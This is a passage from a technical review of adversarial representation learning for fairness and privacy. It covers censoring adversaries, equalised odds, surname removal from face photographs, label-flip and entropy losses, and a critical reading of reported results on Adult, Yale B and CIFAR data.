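| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.651 |
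| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.802 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.771 |

Income is hard to predict from these records, and even without an adversary the two error rates add up to 0.275, well above the minimum of 0.197. The bound therefore did not limit these classifiers. A weight of 5 removed most of the discrimination and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight to 50 lowered it by another 3.5 points and removed almost no more discrimination. At t = 3 the best of the five models scored 0.738, slightly worse than predicting a low income for everybody.

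The bound matters more when Y is easier to predict, because even better data or a better model cannot bring the errors below it. How serious those errors are depends on what Y records. If Y is a manager's past hiring decisions, an apparent error may be a departure from a biased judgement, and Zemel and colleagues point out that systems trained on historical data inherit past biases. But if Y is readmission, telling a hospital that a high-risk patient is low-risk in order to equalise the rates is a real mistake about that patient, which makes parity hard to defend as the goal for the Diabetes task.

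### Criteria that allow for different base rates

One reply is to keep the adversary but replace parity with another criterion. Equalised odds requires a classifier to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both groups. Equal opportunity requires only one of these rates to match. A perfect classifier satisfies both criteria whatever the base rates, so neither forces errors as parity does when base rates differ.

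A classifier that identifies 60 per cent of high earners and wrongly flags 5 per cent of low earners, among both men and women, satisfies equalised odds. At Adult's base rates, it would give the positive decision to 22 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women. That difference, a discrimination of 0.11, violates statistical parity.

Madras and colleagues adapted the adversary to equalised odds in 2018 by giving it Y as well as R. They divide people into four sets by S and Y, average the adversary's errors within each set, and weight the sets equally. The fact that high earners are more often men no longer helps the adversary, since it already receives income as Y. The encoder only has to hide sex among people with the same Y. Their bound for parity carries over, with the best possible adversary's score now limiting the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates. For equal opportunity,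 they keep only the two sets with one value of Y.

On Adult, the adversary designed for a given fairness criterion tended to give the best accuracy when the classifier had to nearly satisfy that criterion. Madras and colleagues also used the equalised-odds version for their ten held-back tasks about patients' insurance claims, hiding whether a patient was over 70. The gap in error rates was about 20 per cent smaller on average than for a network trained directly on each task without any fairness goal. Of the five methods they compared, theirs was the fairest on seven of the ten tasks. On one task the gap fell from 0.419 to 0.199.

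Equalised odds is measured against the recorded Y, so it offers no protection if Y itself reflects discrimination. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) considers another criterion, accuracy parity, which requires equal overall error rates across groups and also permits a perfect classifier. Hiding S does not automatically achieve accuracy parity. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, the difference between men's and women's error rates stayed between 0.106 and 0.116 at every weight on the adversary.

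### Adversarial methods in comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent comparison, tested seven fairness methods on 136 combinations of data set and sensitive attribute, drawn from 44 data sets, and found no consistent winner. Adversarial debiasing and Zemel and colleagues' cluster method both tended to rank well, but their positions varied widely. The adversarial method often lost a lot of accuracy in exchange for fairness, and the cluster method sometimes failed to train, as Edwards and Storkey had found ten years earlier. The adversary in this comparison receives only the classifier's output, so the results provide little evidence about representations meant for reuse.

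In *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025), Sahyouni, Vowels and colleagues reran Edwards and Storkey's method. They compared four approaches on the Adult dataset, three of them adversarial, by training random forests on the finished representations. Their new loss, which has no adversary and rewards accuracy that is both high and similar across groups, came first on both statistical parity and equalised odds. The 2015 method came second, ahead of Madras and colleagues' version. The new loss gave 18.6 per cent less discrimination than the 2015 method and a 44.1 per cent smaller equalised-odds gap.

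Adversarial debiasing did much worse in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), also on Adult with gender as S. Its discrimination averaged 16.3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.5, compared with 1.3 points for a simple penalty on discrimination, and it was slightly less accurate. However, Zhao and Gordon had reached 3.2 points in 2019 with the same kind of method, and their accuracy of 83.4 per cent was higher than that of any method in the newer comparison. Data preparation may differ, but the poor result looks more like a training failure than a limit on what an adversary can achieve.

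Researchers still use adversaries despite this, often with an extra safeguard. *FairITR* (2026), which learns rules for choosing each patient's treatment, adds a penalty on the covariance between S and each output because adversarial training can be unstable. For a binary S, this penalty shrinks the difference between the groups' average outputs. Like L_z, the penalty alone would not detect group differences that leave the averages equal, but the adversary still can.

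*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) instead checks the adversary itself, in models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. At full strength, the adversary's log-loss ended within 0.005 of its chance level. At a tenth of that strength, the adversary learned to predict the students' group in some of the models, which suggests that the near-chance result was not simply a programming error. But even for the best possible adversary, a log-loss 0.005 below chance allows discrimination of up to 0.10 between groups of equal size, and slightly more between unequal ones.

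## Removing surnames from photographs of faces

In their second experiment, Edwards and Storkey used the adversary to remove surnames printed over photographs of faces. S is 1 for a photograph with text and 0 for one without. R is the finished picture, so the whole autoencoder acts as the encoder. With no Y to predict, the loss becomes

L = α × (average of ‖X − R‖²) + βD.

The first term compares the output with the input, including any text. It therefore rewards the encoder for copying every photograph exactly, even one with a name across it, and only D rewards the encoder for removing the letters.

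D also affects what replaces the surnames. A grey rectangle would hide the name, but photographs without text contain no grey rectangles, so the adversary would soon learn that a rectangle means text. The encoder could add rectangles to the clean photographs too, but this would raise the reconstruction error. The loss is lower if the encoder fills the gap with something that passes for the missing part of the face.

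### Training without before-and-after pairs

To learn to remove text, Edwards and Storkey's method needs only unaligned data, meaning some pictures with text and some other pictures without it. Each picture needs a yes-or-no label for whether it contains text, but nobody has to outline the text. Training on pairs of the same photograph with and without text is the more obvious approach, but such pairs are often hard to get. A hospital may not have kept the unmarked original of an X-ray that a doctor wrote on, and few people have photographs of the same car with and without its licence plate.

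They used the 10k US Adult Faces data set, which contains 10,168 photographs. They reduced each one to a 100 × 80 pixel greyscale image and printed text at a random place on half of the training images. They set aside 200 photographs for validation and 49 for testing, and kept two versions of each set, one with the text and one without.

Edwards and Storkey therefore had the clean original of every training image, but withheld it to imitate a case where none exists. Anyone with clean photographs could print artificial names on them and train on the resulting pairs. Unaligned training is more useful when the private marks are hard to imitate, as handwriting on an X-ray might be. They did not train a network on pairs for comparison, so their experiment does not measure how much quality the unaligned method loses.

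With real unaligned data, the adversary can learn any difference between the two collections, even one unrelated to text. Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays show a fracture, and doctors write on 80 per cent of those but only 20 per cent of the others. An adversary could then predict S correctly 80 per cent of the time just from whether there was a fracture, so training would push the encoder to hide fractures. The surname experiment avoids this problem because the photographs that received text, and the position of the text, were chosen at random, so the faces themselves could not help the adversary predict S.

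### One photograph through the system

The encoder consists of a patch classifier and a patch autoencoder. It works on patches of 5 × 5 pixels, 320 of which fit edge to edge in a photograph, whereas the adversary receives the whole output image.

| Network | Input | Hidden layers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch classifier | 25 pixels | 200 units | probability that the patch contains text |
| Patch autoencoder | 25 pixels | 2,000 units | 25 new pixels |
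| Adversary | the finished picture | two convolutional layers with ten 3 × 3 filters each, then 1,000 units | probability that the picture contains text |

(A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture and applies the same weights at every position, so it can detect a letter wherever it appears.)

The patch classifier estimates the probability that a patch contains text. If this is 0.7 or less, the encoder copies the patch unchanged. Otherwise, the patch autoencoder produces 25 new pixels to replace it. The encoder then assembles the patches into R and passes it to the adversary.

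Edwards and Storkey trained the patch classifier beforehand, labelling every patch from a photograph with text as "text", although most of these patches probably contained none. This labelling can still work. If the surname touches 32 of the 320 patches, a photograph with text supplies 288 ordinary patches labelled "text", and a clean photograph supplies 320 labelled "no text". A good classifier would then give an ordinary patch a probability of about 47 per cent of being "text". Pieces of letters occur almost only in photographs with text, so their probability would be close to 100 per cent, well above the threshold. Strands of hair and the rims of glasses are harder to classify because they can look like pen strokes in such a small patch.

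Most of the face survives because the encoder copies it. But the choice between copying and replacing a patch is discrete and provides no useful gradient, so the adversary's gradient can change only the patch autoencoder. If the patch classifier misses part of a letter, the encoder copies that part into the output, and ordinary gradient training against the adversary cannot remove it.

The patch autoencoder has far more hidden units than pixels, so it is large enough to reproduce the letters, and it learns to remove them because of the adversary. The autoencoder receives only the pixels in its own patch. If a letter covers half the patch, the autoencoder can extend the visible half, but if the letter covers all of it, the autoencoder has to fill the gap without information about whether cheek or hair surrounds it. Edwards and Storkey expected a convolutional autoencoder trained on more photographs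 to do much better, because it could use a wider area of the image.

Edwards and Storkey set α to 1 and β to 10, but the effect of these weights depends on the scale of the reconstruction error. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a surname covers 100 pixels that each differ by 0.5 from the face beneath. Removing it perfectly adds 25 to that photograph's squared error, or 12.5 on average across all photographs, since only half have text. Against the best possible adversary, hiding S completely lowers βD by at most 6.9. If the program sums the squared errors, as the printed formula does, removing the text would increase the error by more than it lowers βD. If the program averages them over the 8,000 pixels, the error increases by only 0.0016. Anyone reusing the weights would need to know whether the program summed or averaged the errors and how it scaled the pixels.

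Edwards and Storkey used 200 validation photographs to choose the weights, the 0.7 threshold and the other settings. For each photograph, they measured the mean squared error between the clean original and the output for the version with text. They therefore used pairs to choose settings, though not to train the networks' parameters. The patch autoencoder alone has about 102,000 parameters, so it could hardly have learned what faces look like from the choice of a few settings with 200 pairs. A hospital with no pairs would need another way to choose its settings, such as writing artificial notes on a few unmarked X-rays.

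### What the pictures support

The published results are sample photographs from the test set, before and after censoring. They show that the method can remove a surname and leave a believable face. Edwards and Storkey call the outputs "quite plausible" but say that artefacts become apparent when zooming in. They don't report the adversary's accuracy or the reconstruction error on the test images, so readers can't tell how often the method fails or how close the new pixels come to the original ones.

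If a person can find the artefacts by zooming in, a later classifier could probably learn to find them too, so R is probably not independent of S. That leak does little harm here, because knowing that a photograph once had a name on it does not reveal the name.

A more serious problem is that R could be independent of S and still reveal the name. Suppose the encoder replaced "Smith" with slightly lighter skin and "Jones" with slightly darker skin, so that the shades occurred in the same proportions as in clean photographs. No adversary could tell which pictures had contained text, but anyone who knew the rule could work out the name.

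This example is artificial, but milder versions of it could occur with this design. The patch autoencoder computes its new pixels from the pixels with letters on them, and the reconstruction term rewards it for keeping the two similar. Faint traces of the letters could therefore survive if the adversary failed to detect them. A direct test would be to train a classifier to distinguish between surnames using the finished pictures. Edwards and Storkey's adversary predicts only whether there is text, so its accuracy, had it been reported, would not have shown whether the surnames could still be told apart.

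The experiment also does not show how much the adversary contributes. The patch classifier finds the text, and the adversary influences only what replaces it. One useful control would have kept the patch classifier and filled each flagged patch with the average of the nearest unflagged pixels. Another would have trained the patch autoencoder, without an adversary, to restore clean patches with some pixels blanked out. If either had produced equally plausible faces, the adversary would have added little.

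Edwards and Storkey argue that Zemel and colleagues' cluster method would be extremely hard to apply here. It would build each output as a weighted average of template images, and an average of even 50 faces would not preserve a particular person's features. This is a good reason to prefer a neural network to clusters for photographs, but it is not evidence that the network needs an adversary.

Even if the surname is removed perfectly, anyone with a named photograph of the same person could match the two faces. The technique is better suited to X-rays, where the patient may be easier to identify from the writing than from the image.

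### QR codes and pasted faces

In a follow-up feasibility study, *Protecting Visual Secrets Using Adversarial Nets*, Raval, Machanavajjhala and Cox (2017) used a similar method to hide QR codes. They trained one network to alter images and another to attack the altered images, balancing the attacker's success against the reconstruction error.

Pittaluga and colleagues consider text and QR codes relatively simple targets, and say that adversarial training learns to "detect and blur the relevant regions". This overstates the role of adversarial training in the surname experiment, where the separately trained patch classifier detected the regions.

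Two of the three researchers behind the QR-code method later tested it on other images. In *Olympus*, Raval, Machanavajjhala and Pan (2019) pasted faces onto about half of the pictures in CIFAR10, which are 32 × 32 pixels and show ten kinds of object. Each face measured 10 × 10 pixels, about a tenth of the picture, and went in a random position. S recorded whether the picture contained a face, so the task closely resembled the surname experiment. They measured utility by how well an existing classifier could still recognise the object, and tested privacy by training a new attacker on the altered pictures.

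The QR-code method balanced privacy and utility well on the pasted faces, but failed on two other data sets. One showed people performing actions such as walking and boxing, and the other showed drivers doing things such as texting and drinking at the wheel. In both, S was the person's identity, and the classifier had to recognise the activity. Raval and colleagues explain that the method tries to reconstruct the picture without the private information, which works when that information is separate from the useful part. A pasted face has its own pixels, but a driver's body provides evidence of both identity and activity. Blurring or pixelating the pictures gave high privacy or high utility on these data sets, but not both.

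*Olympus* drops the goal of reconstructing the picture and learns to alter images so that the existing classifier still works on them, whatever they look like. On the pictures with pasted faces, five kinds of attacker did only 3 to 7 percentage points better than guessing, while an attacker given the unaltered pictures was right almost every time. Object recognition accuracy fell by about 17 per cent. But the altered images look like noise to people, so the method would not help someone who wanted to publish a portrait with the name removed.

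### Finding the private region and covering it

A more direct approach is to train a detector to find private regions and then cover them. In *Connecting Pixels to Privacy and Utility*, Orekondy, Fritz and Schiele (2018) built a data set of private images in which annotators outlined many kinds of personal information. In a user study, they found that obscuring only the relevant regions protected privacy while keeping the images useful, and that changing the size of the regions changed the balance between privacy and usefulness. Their automatic system achieved trade-offs within 83 per cent of the performance of manual redaction.

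Edwards and Storkey's system also starts by detecting the private region, but it learns from one label per photograph instead of detailed outlines, so its training data takes much less work to produce. Orekondy and colleagues' outlines give the detector more precise information and make it possible to measure how much private material it misses.

A region that the detector misses remains fully visible, so one precaution is to hide everything by default. Raval, Srivastava and colleagues built two such systems for Android phones in *What You Mark is What Apps See*. With PrivateEye, users mark the parts of a flat surface, such as a whiteboard, that an app may receive from the camera. WaveOff does the same for three-dimensional objects. *Adversarial Mask Generation for Preserving Visual Privacy* automates a similar idea by revealing only the parts of an image needed for a particular annotation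 task. Hiding by default makes accidental exposure less likely, but a user who wants to share a whole portrait would still have to mark almost all of it as safe.

Covering a surname with a solid block guarantees that the block's pixels reveal nothing about the letters, because every pixel has the same value whatever the letters were. Edwards and Storkey's method gives no such guarantee. The width of the block may still suggest the length of the name, unless every block is the same size. The block also spoils the picture and shows that something is missing.

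Inpainting gives this protection and still looks natural. The program deletes the pixels in the private region, then fills the hole using only the surrounding picture. If the deleted region covers all the letters, the new pixels cannot contain traces of them. Edwards and Storkey's patch autoencoder, by contrast, receives the letters as input and has to learn to keep them out of its output.

By 2025, tools could remove text without training an adversary for each kind of private information. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, uses text recognition to find words in an image, identifies which are personal information and covers them with solid boxes. It also has a version for medical scans. General image models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image could remove an object from a photograph in response to a written instruction, with a more natural result. But such a model may also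 change parts of the face the user wanted to keep, and an online service receives the original photograph with the name still on it. A hospital would therefore have good reason to prefer solid boxes, or inpainting on its own computers.

All of these tools work best when the secret is confined to a particular region of the image. Raval and colleagues point out in *Olympus* that blurring a person's face may not hide their identity, because clothing and surroundings can reveal it. Gender is even harder to hide because the clues to it are spread across the whole face, and Edwards and Storkey left its removal to future work as a more challenging problem.

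## Hiding image categories from classifiers trained afterwards

Evidence that a photograph shows an army base can be almost anywhere in the image, including the vehicles, fences, buildings and clothes, whereas a surname takes up a small part of it. In 2018 Pittaluga and colleagues trained encoders to hide scene categories such as this. To test an encoder, they froze its weights, trained a new classifier on its outputs until the classifier stopped improving, and measured the classifier's accuracy. Edwards and Storkey had not reported such a test for either of their experiments.

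The photographs came from Places-365, a large collection of pictures labelled by scene category. Pittaluga and colleagues used two groups of ten categories and turned each category into a yes-or-no question. Half of the pictures for each question belonged to the category and half came from the other nine in its group, so guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. The encoder converts a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 28 × 28 image with three channels, which doesn't have to look like a photograph.

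### Why a defeated classifier recovers

During joint training, the encoder can keep the adversary's accuracy at chance without removing much information. Suppose the adversary learns to recognise army bases by their vehicles. The encoder then disguises vehicles, and the adversary's accuracy falls to 50 per cent. When the adversary learns to use fences, the encoder disguises those, and it may leave vehicles visible again because the adversary no longer responds to them. The adversary keeps lagging behind these changes, even though every version of the encoder leaves some cue in its output. Once the encoder stops changing, a new classifier can train on its output for as long as it takes to find that cue.

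Pittaluga and colleagues stress these redundant cues. They also point out that domain adaptation does not have this problem, because it only has to confuse a fairly simple domain classifier during training.

The other cause of recovery is that a later classifier can reverse the answers of a confidently wrong adversary. The usual losses push the encoder towards producing such an adversary. Let q be the probability that the adversary gives to "army base" for a photograph of an army base. A common method in generative adversarial networks is to train with the wrong label as the target, which here gives the encoder a loss of −log(1 − q). This is 2.30 when q is 0.9, 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 0.11 when q is 0.1. Because the loss keeps falling as q drops below 0.5, training pushes the encoder past the point where the adversary is equally unsure of both answers.

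Edwards and Storkey's D has the same fault in a stronger form. Its slope, 1 − q, is 0.1 when the adversary is confidently right (q = 0.9) and 0.9 when it is confidently wrong (q = 0.1). D therefore pushes the encoder hardest on photographs that already fool the adversary, driving it to fool the adversary even more.

### The label-flip loss

Pittaluga and colleagues changed the encoder's loss so that it depends on the adversary's confidence and not on whether the adversary is right. For each image, the training program takes the answer that the adversary currently favours and trains the encoder towards the opposite one. The encoder's loss becomes

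−log of the smaller of q and 1 − q.

The encoder's penalty is 2.30 at both q = 0.9 and q = 0.1, with a minimum of 0.69 at q = 0.5. The penalty is now the same whether the adversary is confidently right or confidently wrong, and reversing the adversary's answers gains nothing when they are all 50 per cent. The adversary still trains on the true labels.

The loss requires exactly two classes. With three or more, no class has a single opposite, and the encoder could meet the objective by making the adversary favour some other class.

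### Preventing constant outputs

Pittaluga and colleagues required each number in the output to have a mean of zero and a variance of one across photographs, to prevent the collapse to constant outputs described earlier. Training often collapsed anyway, because layers inside the encoder still saturated.

Batch normalisation, a standard remedy for unstable training, rescales a layer's outputs to have a set mean and variance. In an image network, it usually calculates these over every position in the image as well as over the batch of photographs. The encoder can therefore meet the variance requirement while outputting the same pattern for every photograph, say dark at the edges and bright in the middle. A convolutional network can produce such a pattern, even though it applies the same filters everywhere, because it can detect the edges from the blank values that pad the image.

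Pittaluga and colleagues therefore normalised each position separately, using only the variation between photographs in the batch. They did this after every convolutional layer and removed the layers' biases, which are adjustable constants that could make units output zero for every input. They tested these changes on an encoder that hid army bases. Without normalisation inside the encoder, every output broke the variance rule. With ordinary batch normalisation, 75 per cent of the outputs had no variance at all. Normalising by position but keeping the biases prevented a complete collapse, but 90 per cent of the outputs still had a variance below 0.5. The outputs met the rule only when the encoder was normalised by position and had no biases.

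### Army bases and airport terminals

In the main comparison, the encoder hid one category and preserved another, with sixteen times as much weight on the private category as on the useful one. By the mutual-information argument given earlier, the encoder should keep an isolated clue only if the clue carries more than sixteen times as much information about the useful category as about the private one.

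Training took 860,000 steps. The adversary's step size stayed constant, while the encoder's fell to about 56 per cent of its previous value every 200,000 steps. Late in training, the adversary therefore adapted much faster than the encoder, which is closer to the situation where classifiers are trained after the encoder is fixed. Pittaluga and colleagues found that this schedule significantly affected how well those later classifiers did.

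The table shows accuracy on the private category, measured on validation images for the adversary and on test images for later classifiers.

| Loss for the encoder | Classifier | Army base hidden | Airport terminal hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Adversary, during training | 51.1% | 50.1% |
| Label flip | Adversary, during training | 52.1% | 53.6% |
| Wrong label | Later classifier | 84.3% | 84.5% |
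| Label flip | Later classifier | 65.3% | 73.5% |

Encoders trained with the wrong-label loss did slightly better against the adversary during training but leaked far more to classifiers trained afterwards, so choosing encoders by the adversary's results would have meant choosing the wrong ones. All four encoders used the new normalisation, so the loss accounts for the difference, although Pittaluga and colleagues do not report how much results varied between repeated runs.

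The better encoders still leak considerable information about the category. With 65.3 per cent accuracy on an equal split of army bases and other scenes, the classifier flags army bases about 31 percentage points more often than the other scenes. For airport terminals the gap is 47 points.

Pittaluga and colleagues also trained encoders that relied only on the variance rule to preserve usefulness, and compared them with a simple blur. Each figure below is the accuracy of a classifier trained afterwards.

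| Encoder | Army base | Airport terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Blur | 91.4% | 86.9% |
| Hide army base | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| Hide airport terminal | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Hide army base, preserve airport terminal | 65.3% | 91.6% |
| Hide airport terminal, preserve army base | 95.6% | 73.6% |

With the variance rule alone, the encoders were hardly selective. The one trained to hide army bases cut accuracy on them by 23 points, but it also cut accuracy on airport terminals by 21. An encoder trained to hide airfields hid army bases better than the army-base encoder did, leaving them detectable only 63.9 per cent of the time. Evidently, the output can have high variance without containing anything useful. Naming a category to preserve made the encoder selective, and did not reduce privacy in these two cases.

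Encoders hid army bases less well when they had to preserve more categories. When only airport terminals were preserved, classifiers trained afterwards detected army bases with 65.3 per cent accuracy. Preserving alleys as well raised this to 71.7 per cent, and adding airfields raised it to 80.7. The choice of category also mattered. Accuracy was 80.1 per cent when the encoder preserved arches instead of airport terminals.

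### Training the later classifier for long enough

Classifiers trained on the original photographs all passed 90 per cent accuracy on validation images within 20,000 steps. On encoded images, classifiers for the private categories took between 1 million and 4.5 million steps to stop improving. Stopping after the usual training time could therefore have made the encoded images seem more private than they were. Pittaluga and colleagues trained until validation accuracy levelled off, divided the step size by ten, and continued until it levelled off again.

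Even this gives only a lower bound on the leakage, because the later classifiers had the same architecture as the adversary and a different one might find other cues. *TrustCLIP* (2026), which trains private image features against an attacker that tries to reconstruct the picture, tested a wider range of attackers. They had one to eight blocks of layers, with layers up to four times as wide, and were trained for 5,000 to 50,000 steps with step sizes that differed by a factor of 100. Larger attackers and longer training brought only marginal gains, which is reasonable evidence that this kind of attack had reached its limit. It is weaker evidence about other kinds, such as attacks that transform the representation before trying to read it. Some encoders are also trained against an ensemble of adversaries, which exposes them to a wider range of classifiers before their weights are frozen.

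### Maximising the adversary's uncertainty

Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, changed the encoder's loss in a way that works for any number of classes. They start from an example with three classes, where the first is the true one. One adversary gives the classes probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5, and another gives each class 0.33. Both give the true class the same probability, so both have a log-loss of 1.11, and training the encoder to raise the log-loss favours neither outcome. But the uneven prediction still indicates that the third class is more likely than the second. Its entropy is 1.01, while the uniform prediction has the maximum for three classes, 1.10.

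Their encoder therefore tries to make the adversary's answers uniform. For m classes, it minimises the predictor's log-loss plus a weight times

KL(adversary's probabilities ‖ uniform) = log m − H(adversary's probabilities).

The adversary still trains to predict S, but it and the encoder no longer optimise the same quantity in opposite directions, so the game is non-zero-sum.

The three-class example is less decisive than it looks because it concerns a single image. Over all the images for which a correct adversary gives those uneven probabilities, its average log-loss is 1.01, which equals the entropy. As the earlier identity for D implies, raising the log-loss and raising the entropy are the same goal against the best possible adversary. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017) had already derived the entropy form for the older loss in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*.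 Any advantage of Roy and Boddeti's version must come from how it treats imperfect adversaries, which include every adversary used in practice.

The encoder's loss does not use the true value of S, so the encoder can also learn from examples where S is not recorded. The adversary still needs some examples with S recorded.

Equal probabilities are the right target only if the classes are equally common. Roy and Boddeti prove that when S and Y are independent, the ideal encoder makes the adversary assign every class the same probability. But if 67 per cent of the people in a data set are men and R reveals nothing about sex, the best adversary assigns "man" a probability of 67 per cent, not 50. An encoder can lower that to 50 per cent only by exploiting the adversary's mistakes.

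For two classes, the entropy loss and the label-flip loss both reach their minimum at 50 per cent. But when the adversary assigns 99 per cent probability to the correct class, the slope with respect to the raw score is 0.99 for the label-flip loss and about 0.045 for the entropy loss. The label-flip loss therefore gives the encoder a much stronger signal when the adversary is using a good cue. Neither study compared the two losses experimentally.

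### Circling in a linear game

Roy and Boddeti also argued that their loss makes training more stable, and illustrated this with a game small enough to plot, in which each network is a single number. The encoder multiplies its input, which is always 1, by w₁. The adversary and predictor multiply the result by w₂ and w₃ to get their raw scores. Four examples cover every combination of two values of Y and two of S, so neither the adversary nor the predictor can do better than give a probability of 50 per cent.

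With w₃ held at zero and the older likelihood loss, they found that the encoder and adversary rotate around the stationary point w₁ = w₂ = 0 without approaching it. The reason follows from the gradients. In continuous time,

dw₁/dt = ½ w₂ tanh(w₁w₂/2) and dw₂/dt = −½ w₁ tanh(w₁w₂/2).

Multiplying the first rate by w₁ and the second by w₂ gives two terms that cancel, so w₁² + w₂² stays constant. Under these equations, the pair therefore moves along an arc of a circle and stops where w₂ is zero, without getting any nearer to the centre. With the entropy loss, the encoder's update changes sign, so both players shrink the score w₁w₂. Roy and Boddeti found that training converged with this loss.

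Since the input is always 1, R contains no information about S in this game. The game illustrates how training proceeds but doesn't measure how much an encoder leaks.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) finds true orbits in a minimal generative adversarial network, whose generator and discriminator have one parameter each. If the two update simultaneously, they move further from the solution at every step, however small the step, but if they alternate, they settle into a stable cycle around it, as in the game L = θφ. If a censoring encoder cycled this way, freezing it would leave it at an arbitrary point in the cycle.

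Gradient regularisation can also make training converge, without changing the encoder's loss. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) proves that a newer loss for generative networks also "runs in circles and never converges" in the one-parameter game, and that gradient regularisation makes it converge from nearby starting points.

In a slightly more complex test, Roy and Boddeti drew points from four overlapping clusters and hid each point's colour while preserving its shape. A classifier trained afterwards identified the colour 70 per cent of the time with the likelihood loss and 63 per cent with the entropy loss.

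### Lighting on faces

The Extended Yale B data set contains photographs of 38 people lit from five directions. Y is the person and S is the direction of the light. The direction is unrelated to who the person is, so in principle an encoder can hide it completely without reducing utility. A random guess of the direction is right 20 per cent of the time. The standard split has only 190 photographs for training and 1,096 for testing.

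A classifier trained afterwards on the output of Roy and Boddeti's method identified the lighting in 40 per cent of the test photographs, compared with 57 per cent for the likelihood method of Xie and colleagues. With either method, classifiers identified the person 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent from the original photographs.

However, Roy and Boddeti took the 57 per cent from the earlier paper, so the two figures come from different classifiers trained afterwards. The choice of classifier can make a large difference. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015) reports that, using a single representation of the same faces, a random forest identified the lighting 43.5 per cent of the time and a logistic regression 56.5 per cent. That is a gap of 13 points, compared with the 17 points credited to the entropy loss.

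An accuracy of 40 per cent is twice the chance level. Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, got down to chance in the same year by replacing training in turns with a direct calculation. They made the predictor and the adversary linear and used squared error for both. A formula then gives the best adversary for any encoder, and a single eigenvalue calculation gives the best encoder. The encoder can be non-linear if the calculation uses a kernel, a function that measures similarity between inputs. The lighting could then be identified 20 per cent of the time and the person 86 per cent. The encoder is guaranteed to be the best only against linear adversaries.

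Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, report 20 per cent for lighting and 90 per cent for identity. Their "focal entropy" pushes the adversary to confuse each class with the classes most similar to it, because confusing dissimilar classes, such as cats and lorries, proves little. But on the Yale faces they counted all five lighting directions as similar, which makes focal entropy the same as ordinary entropy. The improvement there must come from something else, perhaps their encoder, which puts private information in a separate part of the representation that they later discard. Their table also lists the older entropy result as 57 per cent instead of 40, which makes the improvement look larger than it was.

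### Sex in the Adult data

On the Adult data, Roy and Boddeti's method predicted income with 84.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.4 for the likelihood method and 85 for the original records. The classifier trained afterwards identified sex correctly 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67.7 for the likelihood method.

The difference in hiding sex means very little. Judging by figures in Sadeghi and colleagues' paper, always answering "man" would be right about 67.4 per cent of the time on their test data. Classifiers score close to that against both methods, and the one that scored 65.5 per cent was slightly bad, since it could have done better by always answering "man". As in the earlier example of the flag for a minority, accuracy is a poor measure of leakage when one group is much larger than the other.

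Roy and Boddeti claimed a larger success on a German credit data set, with 86.3 per cent accuracy in predicting credit ratings and 72.7 per cent for a classifier trained afterwards to recover the hidden attribute. Sadeghi and colleagues, who include Boddeti, list the same method at 72.5 and 80.0 per cent, similar to rival methods, so Roy and Boddeti's figures are best disregarded.

### The floor set by the task

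Roy and Boddeti's other experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of ten kinds of object. Y is whether the picture shows a living thing, and S is which of the ten kinds it shows. They describe the ideal result as an accuracy of 100 per cent for Y and 10 per cent for S, the chance level for ten classes.

No encoder can reach that ideal. Six of the classes are living things (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse) and four are not. Suppose someone knows for certain whether a picture shows a living thing, and knows nothing else. They answer "cat" for every living thing and "ship" for everything else. They are right about one in six of the living things, which make up 60 per cent of the pictures, and one in four of the rest:

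0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

A representation that allows perfect prediction of Y also allows at least 20 per cent accuracy on S. When all the classes are equally common, this minimum is the number of groups divided by the number of classes.

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 groups of five, such as "fish" or "household furniture". Y is the group and S is the class. The floor is again 20 per cent, although Roy and Boddeti give 1 per cent as the ideal. If the predictor sometimes gets the group wrong, the floor is a fifth of its accuracy, because anyone can guess one of the five classes in the predicted group.

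The last column of this table applies that rule to Roy and Boddeti's results on CIFAR-100. They trained each later classifier for 100 passes through the data.

| Encoder | Group predicted correctly | Class, by later classifier | Class, by guessing within the predicted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No censoring | 72.0% | 30.7% | 14.4% |
| Likelihood loss | 71.3% | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| Entropy loss, weakest censoring | 71.2% | 16.9% | 14.2% |
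| Entropy loss, stronger censoring | 63.8% | 8.4% | 12.8% |
| Entropy loss, stronger still | 59.1% | 2.8% | 11.8% |

Censoring worked on this task. The unprotected network leaked 16 points more than its predictions did. The likelihood loss removed nearly all of that excess and lowered accuracy by less than a point.

The table does not support Roy and Boddeti's conclusion that the entropy loss does far better than the likelihood loss. At about 71 per cent accuracy, the entropy loss leaked slightly more. Its apparent advantage comes from the last two rows, where the later classifier did worse than someone guessing from the predicted group. That classifier had failed to learn, so its results cannot measure what R contains, and longer training or other settings might have revealed far more.

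The same thing happened on CIFAR-10. One encoder trained with the entropy loss predicted Y correctly 92.3 per cent of the time, and the later classifier identified the class 12 per cent of the time. Guessing the class from the predictor's answer would have been right at least 18 per cent of the time, however the predictor's errors were divided between living and non-living things. There was also little to hide, since the later classifier scored only 23.4 per cent on the network with no censoring, four points above the floor.

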